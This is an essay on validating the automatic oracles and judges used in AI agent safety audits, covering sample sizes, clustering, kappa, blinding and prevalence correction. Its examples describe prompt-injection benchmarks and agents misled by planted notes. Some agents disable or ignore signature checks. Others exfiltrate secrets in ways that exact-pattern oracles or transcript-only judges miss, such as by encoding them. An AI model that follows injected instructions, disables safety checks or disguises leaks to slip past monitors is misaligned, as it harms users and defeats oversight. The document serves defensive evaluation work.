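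| Disagreement rate to rule out (one-sided 95%) | Cases needed with no disagreement | Cases needed with one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With a two-sided interval, the sample sizes needed to rule out disagreement rates of 5% and 1% rise to 72 and 368. The smallest sample that can rule out a rate of 10% is 36.

These figures apply to whichever group the auditors want to make a claim about. To show that the oracle misses fewer than 5% of violations, they need 59 violations, and adding non-violations doesn't help. To show that it also raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of non-violations, they need 59 non-violations as well, for a total of 118 cases. Lowering both limits to 1% requires 598 cases, or about 100 hours of work for one rater at ten minutes an episode.

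*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about code review. If 2% of items have a clear defect, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one moves the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Even if the reviewer catches both, the exact interval for the detection rate runs from 16% to 100%. The intervals are much narrower in its other example, a set with 40 defects and 80 sound items. If every label were right, their lower limits would be 91.2% for defects and 95.5% for sound items.

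A test that allows no disagreements is risky because even good oracles make mistakes. An oracle with a true disagreement rate of only 1% has a 55% chance of passing such a test on 59 cases. If the auditors plan 93 cases and allow one disagreement, its chance of passing rises to 76%.

Auditors have to choose the sampling plan beforehand. Suppose they start with 59 cases, find one disagreement, and only then add 34 more to reach 93. An oracle with a 5% disagreement rate gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

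### When cases are not independent

The 36 episodes might be 12 attacks that the auditors ran three times each. If the oracle labels the first run of an attack correctly, it will probably label the other two correctly as well, so the repeat runs add less evidence than new attacks would.

Kwon's results show how much this can matter. Kwon ran four versions of a code-review system three times each on the same eight cases, and in 21 of the 32 combinations of version and case, all three runs had the same outcome. In the most promising comparison, one version found the planted bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If each version's 24 runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant. When Kwon grouped the three runs of each case, it rose to 0.0625. Kwon dropped the claim and concluded that the study needed more cases, because extra runs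 of the same eight would not help.

A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, such as the runs of one attack, and *ρ* measures how strongly errors bunch together. *ρ* is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the cases in a cluster are always right or wrong together. The formula follows from a standard error for clustered data that Bowyer and colleagues discuss, if the clusters are equal in size.

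For 12 attacks with three runs each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 36 episodes count as about 18 independent ones. The lower limit for overall agreement then falls from 90.3% to 81.5%. If *ρ* is 1, the episodes count as 12 and the limit is 73.5%.

Auditors can't estimate *ρ* from a perfect result, because it contains no errors that could cluster. The standard error for clustered data is also zero. They have to take *ρ* from earlier checks in which the oracle made mistakes, or assume the worst case and use the number of attacks as the sample size. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals, and that model depends on a prior for how similar results within a cluster are.

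*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.917, with a 95% interval of 0.882 to 0.953, between a language model and an expert. The model decided which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, each of 600 invented office tasks required. The expert relabelled a random 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's decisions. Noyan counted only permissions that the task's department was allowed to hold, which left 688 yes-or-no decisions, about 11 per task. The expert and the model disagreed on 20 of them.

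The formula behind that interval treats the 688 decisions as independent, although they come from 60 tasks. A model that misunderstands a task could easily get several of its permissions wrong at once. The effective sample size depends on how often this happens:

| Assumed *ρ* | Effective number of decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 688 |
| 0.05 | 452 |
| 0.1 | 336 |
| 0.2 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 110 |
| 1 | 60 |

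With a *ρ* of 0.1, the interval for kappa would widen to about 0.87 to 0.97.

The published interval is probably about right here, because the disagreements show no sign of bunching in a few tasks. Noyan reports that all the permissions matched in 68.3% of the tasks (41 of 60), so the 20 disagreements were spread over 19 tasks, though elsewhere Noyan gives the number of tasks as 20. If the disagreements had fallen at random, they would have touched about 17 tasks. If two badly misunderstood tasks had produced all 20 disagreements, kappa and its published interval would have been about the same, but the interval would have been far too narrow.

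Agreement also depends on the unit being counted. In the study, the model and the expert matched on 97.1% of decisions but differed on at least one decision in about a third of the tasks. Someone who wants to know how often a task gets exactly the right permissions needs the second figure. An audit's headline rate counts episodes, so its validation should measure agreement per episode, even if the raters answer ten questions about each one.

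### The dispute over small samples

Some researchers consider a few dozen cases far too few for kappa. Eagan and colleagues, who work on coding text in education research, simulated pairs of raters and counted how often a sample's kappa was above a threshold while the true kappa was below it. Keeping this under 5% of the time took samples of 400 or even 2,000, depending on how common the label was.

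He, Baker and colleagues, in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, reply that this counts trivial errors as failures. If the threshold is 0.70, a true kappa of 0.69 with a sample kappa of 0.71 counts against the method just as much as a true kappa of 0.30 would. They fixed the true kappa at various distances below the threshold and drew 100,000 samples for each combination. With 40 cases and a threshold of 0.8, they found:

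| True kappa | Samples with a kappa above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26.5% |
| 0.70 | 14.4% |
| 0.60 | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.6% |

With a small sample, raters slightly below the standard therefore often pass, but those far below it rarely do. Researchers who need more certainty can use a moderately larger sample or require a higher kappa. With 200 cases and a threshold of 0.75, a rater with a true kappa of 0.65 passes only 2.4% of the time.

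This is a good answer to the demand for 2,000 cases, but part of it doesn't suit oracle checks. He and colleagues suggest tolerating a false pass up to 20% of the time, by analogy with power analysis, where researchers commonly accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. An auditor who passes a bad oracle makes the opposite mistake, accepting something that isn't true, and the usual tolerance for that is 5%. He and colleagues say readers can use their tables with the 5% tolerance too. At that level, 40 cases and a threshold of 0.8 are enough to exclude a true kappa of 0.6 but not one of 0.7.

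Their simulated raters also used the two labels about equally often, so the results don't justify relying on a sample with four violations and 32 non-violations.

According to the tables in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa* (Bujang and Baharum, 2017), a study with two equally common labels needs 27 cases for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true kappa of 0.9 from one of 0.5, and 32 for a 90% chance. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.7 takes 79 cases for an 80% chance and 96 for a 90% chance. A sample of 36 is therefore large enough only for the first comparison.

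Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, could not reproduce some of these tables. They also object to the rows that test against a kappa of zero, since nobody would be satisfied with raters who merely beat chance, and they suggest testing against at least 0.4. But for two labels, their methods give the same sample sizes as the method Bujang and Baharum used, so the figures above are probably safe to use.

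A perfect score is also much stronger evidence than a kappa that just clears a threshold. If the true kappa is 0.7 and the labels are balanced, 14.4% of 40-case samples have a kappa above 0.8, but only about 0.15% have no disagreements. The 36-case result is therefore strong evidence against a true kappa of 0.7.

Serious faults usually show up with even fewer cases, so an auditor who worries that the oracle is broken can get a convincing answer in an afternoon. The customer-service scoring that Junjie Chen examined recognised only about 17% of failed episodes, so it had about a one-in-8,000 chance of labelling five of them correctly in a row. The scripts in Bo Chen's pilot had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%, and would have had practically no chance of passing 36 balanced cases.

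A few dozen cases are much less useful for detecting rare errors. An oracle that misses one violation in 50 would still catch all 18 violations about 70% of the time. If a client needs to know that the oracle misses fewer than one leak in 100, the auditors will have to label hundreds of violations or find another kind of evidence.

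## What perfect agreement leaves open at any sample size

Auditors can sometimes avoid sampling. A fixed program gives the same verdict for the same input, so if many episodes end in the same state, people need to label that state only once. Han checked the oracle for SSH configurations this way. The oracle compares each configuration with a fixed policy and reports violations in three classes. Han listed all 216 distinct decision states from the eligible episodes, and two annotators labelled every state for each class without seeing the oracle's verdicts.

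The annotators disagreed on three of their 648 judgements, and a third person, also blind to the verdicts, settled those. Kappa between the two annotators was 1.000, 0.978 and 0.855 for the three classes. The oracle matched the final labels in every class.

Statisticians call a complete list like this a census. It removes sampling error but works only for an oracle with a limited number of distinct inputs. A language model that reads transcripts receives a new input in almost every episode, so there is no short list to label. If a census finds errors, auditors also need to know how many episodes reached each state, because an error on one state could affect a single episode or a thousand.

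Han describes the result as agreement with a rule written in advance, not as proof that the oracle measures the right thing, and lists four limits:

- **Competence.** The annotators had passed a qualifying test, but it used separate, made-up material and did not establish that they could judge the main class of violation. Their agreement there may show only that both followed the coding manual.
- **Independence.** The evidence for it is the procedure. The annotators worked in separate sessions without a shared worksheet, but Han did not verify independently that neither influenced the other.
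- **Few positives.** The class with a kappa of 0.855 had only four positive cases, which are too few to distinguish a good oracle from a lucky one.
- **Timing.** Han took the census before the last of three agent studies had finished. It covers every decision state from the other two, but the last one may have reached states that nobody labelled.

Auditors can fix the timing problem with little effort by listing the states again at the end and labelling only the new ones. More cases would also help with the rare class, but they would not show that the annotators were competent or independent, however many were added.

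### How a review can inflate agreement

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* compares a blind review with one in which the reviewer saw the automatic labels. Agents solved arithmetic word problems using a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result on each call, such as 29 instead of 30. Detectors then labelled each trace, the record of one run, for whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had recovered from a wrong result, whether that result had mattered to the answer, and whether the agent had verified a calculation. The verification detector looked for a repeated calculator call.

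One of the study's authors reviewed 90 of the 180 pilot traces with the automatic labels on screen. Separately, two annotators labelled 40 randomly drawn pilot traces without seeing any labels. The totals differ between questions because some questions did not apply to every trace:

| Question | Author and detector | Blind annotator 1 and detector | Blind annotator 2 and detector | The two annotators |
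|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Did the wrong result matter? | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 19 of 22 |
| Did the agent verify? | 67 of 81 (kappa 0.29) | 31 of 40 (0.28) | 27 of 40 (−0.18) | 30 of 40 (0.29) |

The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is 94.6% for the author's 67 matches out of 67 on correctness, and 82.4% for the 19 out of 19 on recovery. The author chose the traces by hand rather than at random, so these limits don't reliably bound the agreement rate on other traces. The detectors' flags partly guided the choice, which probably made the traces harder than average and agreement less likely.

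The visible labels had the opposite effect. For 67 of the 90 traces, the author confirmed all the automatic labels in one step instead of answering each question. All 67 matches on correctness come from these confirmations, so they are weak evidence on their own. The correctness detector is believable because the blind annotators agreed with it 40 out of 40 times.

Correctness was also the easiest question. The detector compares the number after the words "FINAL ANSWER" with the known solution, and a human does much the same. If auditors pool results across questions, high agreement on easy ones like this can hide a bad detector. Across all four questions, the author and the detectors agreed on 171 of 185 labels, or 92%, although the verification detector was barely usable.

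Even the easy detector made errors on chemistry questions. One model left out the "FINAL ANSWER" line in 25 of 840 traces. In 17 of those, it stated the correct value in ordinary prose, but the detector counted the question as unanswered. The perfect agreement on arithmetic did not reveal this problem, because the arithmetic checks tested a different population of answers.

Tuning had the clearest effect. The original detector agreed with the author on 14 of 18 traces about whether a wrong result had mattered, and missed four cases. The researchers revised the underlying detector after seeing such errors, then checked it on the same traces, and agreement rose to 18 of 18. The revision may well have been an improvement, since in one model's pilot traces it reduced the wrong calculator results that the detector could not classify from 12 of 17 to 2 of 17. But a patch that recognised only those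 four cases would also have scored 18 out of 18.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* reports the scores from before and after the revision and calls the later agreement an upper bound for the revised detector. Auditors who tune an oracle should do the same, and they should still run the final test on new cases. The blind sample here came from the same 180 pilot traces as the earlier review, so about half of its 40 traces had probably been reviewed already.

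On recovery, agreement was 19 of 19 in the review with visible labels, and 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 in the blind review. Visible labels and tuning could explain the higher agreement in the first review, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The author could see the verification detector's labels but still rejected many of them. The detector reported verification in 16 of 81 traces, while the author found real verification in only six. The published counts imply that only four of the detector's 16 reports were right. The detector counted any repeated call as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

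The blind annotators didn't agree well with each other on verification either, so the question probably needs rewriting. The researchers would have to decide whether an agent has "verified" anything when it notices a wrong result and corrects it without calling the calculator again.

### Violations outside the search

Shaikh and Montaruli's hand check of 1,259 transcripts was much larger. They re-judged every disputed verdict and a control sample in twelve passes, one for each agent framework. Concentrating on disputed verdicts is a sensible way to find faults, but they describe no blinding and do not report how many verdicts the reviewers initially questioned. They say the review "converged on the oracle's verdicts", which is weaker evidence than a count of matches with labels that people had locked beforehand.

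Shaikh and Montaruli's oracle looks for the exact text of the collection server's address or the planted secret, and for access to protected files. To check further for misses, they searched every transcript the oracle had cleared for signs that the secret was sent to any other destination, and found none. But this search also relied on the secret's exact text, so both checks could have missed an agent that encoded the secret and sent it to an unexpected address. A person reading the transcript might have noticed, but people read only about 13% of the 9,720 planned runs.

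This is why the paper's caveat that leaks outside the scanned patterns cannot be ruled out matters more than the size of the hand check. If reviewers search for the same patterns as the oracle, they would miss any such leaks even if they read all 9,720 transcripts.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how large such gaps can be. They gave two judges the same language model and the same definition of harm. One judge read the transcript. The other inspected the files and other state that the agent had left behind, without seeing the transcript. Both gave a verdict on 127 episodes in which harm had occurred:

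| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge caught it | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 | 51 |
| Total | 99 | 28 | 127 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge 78%, and the two together 86%. If an audit used only the transcript judge, and people validating it from the same transcripts reached the same verdicts, agreement would be perfect but the audit would still miss 51 of the 127 harms.

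The two judges missed different kinds of harm. The transcript judge missed one episode in which the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary write in the transcript. The state judge mostly missed cases where the agent did harm by complying with an instruction but left the system unchanged. In one test of keylogging, which records what a user types, the state judge inspected the system before the effect had appeared.

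Fixed checks have a similar weakness. A check that watches a single file path reports nothing if the agent writes the stolen data under another name. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a varied set of tasks, then turning the new routes it finds into cheap fixed checks. This seems a good use of a judge that is expensive to run.

Wider coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless episodes, the state judge raised 14 and the transcript judge six. A combined judge, given both kinds of evidence, did not solve the problem. It made about half as many tool calls as the state judge in one of the three test sets, and overall it missed more harms than the state judge.

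The human labels in that test set were based on transcripts. It was the only test set where the transcript judge did better than the state judge, catching 67% of harms compared with 64%. Part of that lead may be because the transcript judge and the human raters used the same evidence.

### Agreement with a rule and evidence for the rule

Raters can see everything relevant and still confirm a bad rule. Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found this in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* when they re-examined their earlier experiment, which gave four small language models tools whose descriptions were either clean or contained planted instructions to forward data. Their original grader could report an attack success if the descriptions were poisoned and the agent had used at least two tools, without checking whether the user's task permitted those tools. It therefore counted the same permitted behaviour as harmless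 with clean descriptions and as an attack with poisoned ones.

The grader had flagged 70 distinct requests as successful attacks or attempted hijacks. When Ahmed and Abbas regraded the stored records without using the experimental condition, they found that 58 of the 70 were permitted task completions. The original software was reproducible and had passed its tests, but one test gave the grader a poisoned condition and two tools and treated "attack success" as the correct result, so it contained the same mistake. Human raters who followed that rule would also have agreed with the grader.

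Auditors can test for this fault by keeping the record of the agent's behaviour fixed, changing only the name of the experimental condition, and running the oracle again. If the verdict changes, the oracle is using the condition as evidence of an attack. In the original experiment, 31 "attack success" labels changed. An oracle can pass this test and still apply a wrong rule, and the test can miss the fault if the condition enters through a field that appears to describe behaviour.

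Ahmed and Abbas then wrote a new set of grading rules, and two reviewers independently labelled 96 requests without seeing the condition, the model or any earlier label. The reviewers agreed on all 96, for a kappa of 1.0, but their shared answers differed from the new rules on four:

- In three cases, the reviewers considered the request too malformed to judge, while the rules counted it as a failed task.
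- In the other case, the agent looked up the weather as asked, then sent the result to an outside reviewer without permission. The reviewers called this a completed attack. The rules called it an attempted hijack, because no protected data had moved and the agent had not completed a forbidden goal that the rules defined in advance.

Under the new rules there were no cases in the "attack success" category, and under the reviewers' labels there was one. Ahmed and Abbas kept their rules but do not claim that either answer is the only valid one. More raters would not settle this, because someone has to decide whether sending harmless text to an unauthorised person counts as a successful attack. The blind review covered only the requests that the new rules had classed as interpretable, so nobody checked the other 84 in the same way.

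Raters can also disagree about a concept that has an official label. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied which stored records an agent with long-term memory may use to answer a question. Two annotators labelled 207 record-question pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.981 for whether a record was within the right scope, such as belonging to the right person, but only 0.083 for whether a policy prohibited its use.

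Wang and colleagues therefore describe the "prohibited" label as consistent with a policy field in the published data, not as independently confirmed. They also checked that their main results on finding the right records pointed the same way without the label. Auditors can use the same wording when their evidence shows only that an oracle follows a rule.

A correct label may also be weaker evidence than its name suggests. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, one framework rejected the malicious server's tools in 250 runs, before the model received anything, because their names duplicated those of legitimate tools. The oracle recorded these runs as "resistant". A human rater would have agreed, since no violation had occurred, but the runs don't show whether the model would have resisted. Leaving them out raises that framework's attack success rate from 16.6% to 25.0%, which is similar to the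 rates for most of the other frameworks.

The choice of rule can change an audit's conclusions as well as its counts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks and found that they ranked the same model versions differently. Perfect agreement with each benchmark's own labels would not show which ranking to trust.

### Whether a deterministic oracle needs less checking

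Han replies that the counts depend on the oracle's determinism, which none of the census's four limits affects. The oracle also does not use the agent's statements about its work.

If an audit reports only that the agent produced a valid SSH configuration without a quantum-resistant option, reading the oracle's code and running known-answer controls may be more informative than collecting another hundred human labels. Human raters would mostly repeat the parser's work, and less reliably. A language model judge needs more human checking because its verdict can change with the wording of a transcript or between runs.

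But a deterministic program also repeats its mistakes, as the grader that used the experimental condition did. Han also reports an ordinary bug in a test of whether SSH clients lost quantum-resistant protection. When one client failed to connect, Han's program read the words "no match" in the server's log as the name of an encryption method and recorded a connection that had never happened. Repeating the original test would have produced the same wrong answer. Fixing the program left the other 15 measurements unchanged.

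Han is more cautious about another oracle in the same paper, which detects whether an agent has disabled signature checks in a software installation script. The oracle gave the right answer on 46 hand-built states, which Han calls self-tests and "not evidence of oracle accuracy". Three rounds of attempts to break it had each found a state Han had not imagined, and Han assumes a fourth such state exists.

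That oracle runs the script and tries to install altered software, because the script's text can be misleading. When a planted note called the signature check "flaky", the agent kept the command in all 20 episodes but made the script ignore its result. When the note called the check "redundant", the agent disabled it in 19 of 20 episodes, each time by removing the command. A search for the command would catch those 19 episodes but miss all 20 in which the script ignored the result. The search would still be deterministic, and anyone asked whether the command was present would agree with it.

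A narrow rule is easier to check, but it leaves more to prove about the harm. Han tested several deterministic checks on 16 web server and SSH configurations. Six of the changes took quantum-resistant protection away from at least one of five types of client, and the other ten were legitimate:

| What the check examines | Losses caught, out of six |
|---|---|
| The changed file | 2 |
| The server software's own report of its settings | 4 |
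| A real connection from a client that accepts only quantum-resistant methods | 5 |
| A real connection from an ordinary current client | 6 |

None of the checks flagged any of the ten legitimate changes. Even the ordinary client's perfect score depended on the choice of cases. Han later built a configuration that withdrew protection from an older client but not from the current one, so the check with the current client showed no loss. Someone has to decide which clients' protection counts before any of these checks can be called valid.

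A rule that suits one system can also fail on another. In SSH, the client's order of preference determines which method the connection uses, so moving the quantum-resistant option down the server's list does no harm. On the web server, the same edit made an ordinary client lose quantum-resistant protection.

Auditors with a deterministic oracle can therefore spend less time collecting repeated human labels and more time causing the harm in ways the rule does not mention, then measuring the result directly.

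## How oracle error changes the audit's result

Suppose the 36 matching cases from the earlier example, half of them violations, were a pilot. The auditors then run the oracle on 500 new episodes and it flags 60, so they report a violation rate of 12%. With only 18 clean cases in the pilot, the oracle's specificity could be as low as 81.5%. At that specificity, it would flag about 93 of 500 episodes even if none were violations, so the auditors cannot rule out from the pilot alone that all 60 flags are false alarms.

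That would take a specificity of 88%, and an oracle with that specificity still has a 10% chance of correctly labeling 18 clean pilot cases in a row.

The rate could also be too low. If the oracle never raises a false alarm but catches only 81.5% of violations, the 60 flags imply about 74 violations, or a rate of 14.7%. The pilot is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to nearly 15%.

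### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If auditors know an oracle's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the headline rate. An oracle's flags are either violations that it caught or clean episodes that it flagged by mistake, so:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves this equation for the true rate. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms gives:

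reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the sensitivity and specificity from *ASEval* (96.0% and 96.7%), a reported violation rate of 12% is corrected to 9.4%, or about 47 violations in 500 episodes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the share of flags that are correct as sensitivity × true rate / reported rate. This share is 75% here, so about 45 of the 60 flags would be real and the oracle would have missed two violations.

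The next table applies the correction to the same 12% with other values. The second column gives the chance that an oracle with that specificity would clear all 18 clean pilot cases.

| Specificity | Chance of passing the pilot's clean cases | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 100% | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 81.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| 98% | 70% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
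| 95% | 40% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 15% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 88% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 5% | −3.5% | −4.5% |

Specificity matters much more than sensitivity in this audit because most episodes are clean. Losing one percentage point of specificity adds as many as five false flags, while losing one point of sensitivity makes the oracle miss less than one additional violation. Sensitivity would matter more if most episodes contained violations.

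The formula gives an impossible negative rate when the oracle flags fewer episodes than would be expected from false alarms alone, given its assumed specificity. Auditors usually report zero in that case, but they should also ask whether the assumed specificity is right for this audit.

The correction becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 100%. At 100%, the oracle flags violations and clean episodes at the same rate, so its flags carry no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero. The scripts in Bo Chen's pilot come close, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%. They would flag 55% of episodes if none were violations and 60% if all were. Each change of one percentage point in the reported rate therefore moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

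A perfect validation causes a different problem. If auditors enter the observed 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, the correction leaves the raw rate of 12% (60 flags in 500 runs) unchanged, as if they had proved the oracle faultless. Most of the usual confidence intervals don't fix this. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four, and three of them treat sensitivity and specificity as known. One of those three, the exact interval, is 9.3% to 15.2% here and doesn't account for oracle error. The fourth, by Rogan and Gladen themselves, allows for estimated values, but it relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly.

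The correction also assumes that the oracle performs as well in the audit as it did in the validation. That is a strong assumption if the audit includes new attacks or models, or if the pilot consisted mostly of easy controls. When the validation sample is small, the correction is best used to show how much the headline rate could change, not to replace it.

### Reviewing every flag and sampling the rest

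Auditors can usually do better by reading the 60 flagged episodes. At ten minutes each, this takes one rater ten hours, and the only uncertainty left about false alarms comes from the raters' own mistakes. If the raters confirm 45 of the 60, the audit has found 45 violations, whatever the oracle's specificity is.

The 440 cleared episodes could still contain misses. Reading them all would take more than 70 hours, so the auditors draw 100 at random. If the raters find no violations among the 100, the exact upper limit on the share of misses is 3.6%, or about 16 of the 440. (The limit falls to 14 after adjusting for the 100 episodes already read.) With 45 confirmed flags, the true number of violations is between 45 and 61, and the rate is between 9.0% and 12.2%. If the raters confirm all 60 flags, the rate is between 12.0% and 15.2%.

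If the auditors find one violation among the 100 cleared episodes they read, the best estimate is that the oracle missed four or five violations in all 440, and the upper limit rises to 24. A larger sample narrows the range only slowly. To show that the oracle missed no more than five violations, the auditors would have to read 201 cleared episodes and find none.

This method doesn't require knowing the oracle's sensitivity or specificity, or assuming that a pilot resembles the audit. The raters should still work blind, with the 60 flagged and 100 cleared episodes shuffled together.

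Checking only 36 episodes from the audit, 18 flagged and 18 cleared, would be a poor compromise. If all the verdicts were right, the sample would rule out the possibility that every flag was false. But finding no misses in 18 of the 440 cleared episodes would still allow about 80 misses overall, and the true rate could be as high as 28%.

Reading only the flagged episodes can lower the rate but not raise it. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) shows the effect of checking both what an oracle accepts and what it rejects. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a known software flaw. Its oracle accepts an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. In one complete run, it accepted 1,286 inputs, a success rate of 85.3%.

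Ding and Wu then checked whether the inputs had triggered the intended flaw. Of the accepted inputs, 89 had triggered a different one and ten left too little evidence to tell. Removing all 99 lowers the success rate to 78.8%. But the oracle had rejected 149 inputs because both versions crashed, and 20 of those had triggered the intended flaw in the vulnerable version. Counting those 20 as successes raises the rate to 80.1%. Whether they should count is debatable, since the fixed version may have crashed for another reason. A program and a language model made nearly all of these judgements, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts still need independent validation.

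### Weighting a sample that over-represents some cases

Auditors who sample some groups more heavily than others have to undo this before they estimate an error rate for the whole audit. Ding and Wu's paper contains a good worked example. They also audited the CyberGym tasks themselves, checking for instance whether the description and the official fix concerned the flaw that the task was meant to test. A language model labelled every task twice, and its two labels agreed on 1,400 tasks. Because the same model can make the same mistake twice, reviewers relabelled 90 of these without seeing the model's labels:

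| Model's label | Tasks | Reviewed | Wrong labels found | Tasks each reviewed case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 | 28.4 |
| Fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Description and fix both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Unrelated fix | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
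| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 | |

The oracle's weighted error rate is 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The unweighted rate is 2.2% (two errors in 90 reviewed cases), which would mean about 31 wrong labels. The weighted rate is lower because both errors were in a group that makes up 28% of the sample but only 11% of the tasks, so each reviewed case in that group represents only about six tasks.

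The weighted figure is the better estimate, but it depends heavily on the 40 cases in the first row. A single error there would have represented 28 more wrong labels and raised the weighted rate from 0.85% to 2.9%. Ding and Wu give an approximate upper limit of 7.5% for that row, which would be 85 wrong labels, and rightly say that 0.85% is not an upper bound. They corrected the two labels they knew were wrong but did not subtract the other ten they estimated. The review also left out the 107 tasks on which the model's two labels differed, which experts settled separately. Those tasks were probably harder.

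The human-labelled sample in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is even less like the data it came from. *INFUSE* is a prompt injection benchmark in which a language model decides whether each attack compromised the agent. To check these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues had three models judge the same 2,996 runs, and the models disagreed on 9.1% of them. People then labelled 219 runs without seeing any model's verdict. Of these, 119 were a proportional random sample, and the other 100 were chosen from the runs on which the models had disagreed. Disagreements therefore made up at least 46% of the human sample.

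Oversampling disagreements is a sensible way to study a judge's mistakes, because a random sample of 219 runs would have contained only about 20 disagreements. But it makes the judge look worse than it would on ordinary runs. In this sample, kappa with the human labels was 0.527 for the single judge that scored the whole benchmark and 0.918 for the majority vote of the three models, but neither figure describes agreement across the full collection of runs.

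The single judge was wrong on 37 (17.5%) of the 211 runs that Nguyen and colleagues could score. If those errors were spread evenly over the sample, 17.5% would also be a fair estimate of the judge's error rate on the benchmark. If they all fell on runs where the models disagreed, the weighted error rate would be about 3%.

The direction of the bias can change from one set of runs to another. In the human sample, the single judge reported compromise in 23.7% of runs and people reported it in 27.9%. On the 2,996 shared runs, the single judge reported more compromises than the majority vote, 19.5% compared with 17.6%, and it was the majority vote that closely matched people. Raising the benchmark's average attack success rate from 19.6% to about 23% to correct for the gap in the human sample would therefore probably make it less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues recorded each run's chance of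 selection and say that any estimate for the benchmark has to use weights based on those chances.

### Errors that all go one way

*SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a language model judge against human raters on 100 runs of computer-use agents. The runs were sampled independently of the judge's verdicts, and the raters did not see those verdicts. The judge and the raters agreed on 32 successful attacks and 64 failed ones. In the other four runs, the judge reported a successful attack and the raters disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.911.

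They then applied an exact McNemar test, which uses only the disagreements to check whether false alarms and misses are equally likely. They interpreted the result, p = 0.125, as no evidence of a systematic difference.

With only four disagreements, the test could not have found significant bias at the 0.05 level. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which occurs when all four go the same way. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, or at least nine if one goes the other way. A good oracle produces few disagreements, so in a small validation this test will nearly always find "no evidence" of bias.

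The paper also argues that overlooked attacks have not inflated its success rate, but overlooked attacks would lower that rate. All four errors were false alarms, which raise it.

Estimating the false alarm rate is more useful. The judge flagged four of the 68 runs that people considered clean, so its specificity is 94.1%, with an exact interval from 85.6% to 98.4%. If an oracle with this specificity and perfect sensitivity reported an attack success rate of 12%, the corrected rate would be 6.5%, with a range from zero to 10.5% across the specificity interval. A reported rate of 90% would fall only to 89.4%. Four false alarms in 100 runs therefore distort the result far more when few attacks work than when nearly all do.

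### Errors that cancel

Equal numbers of misses and false alarms leave the headline rate unchanged, but equal counts in one sample don't by themselves show that the oracle is unbiased. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a judge that decides whether a coding agent warned its user about malicious content. A separate check of server logs determines whether the attack succeeded. On a random sample of 192 runs, the judge and the human consensus each counted 20 warnings, or 10.4%. They matched on 17 of these, leaving the judge with three false alarms and three misses. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge is an unbiased estimator of the overall warning rate.

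A different random sample could easily have split the six errors four to two or five to one instead of three to three. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(3 + 3) / 192, or 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the bias runs from about −2.5 to +2.5 points. If the rate based on the judge's labels is 10.4%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 13%. That may be precise enough for the paper's purposes, but it does not show that the bias is zero.

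The human count of 20 warnings is also uncertain. For 15 of the 192 runs, at least one of the two annotators did not give a clear label at first, and the annotators disagreed on about five of the rest. Adjudication therefore settled about 20 labels, as many as there were warnings.

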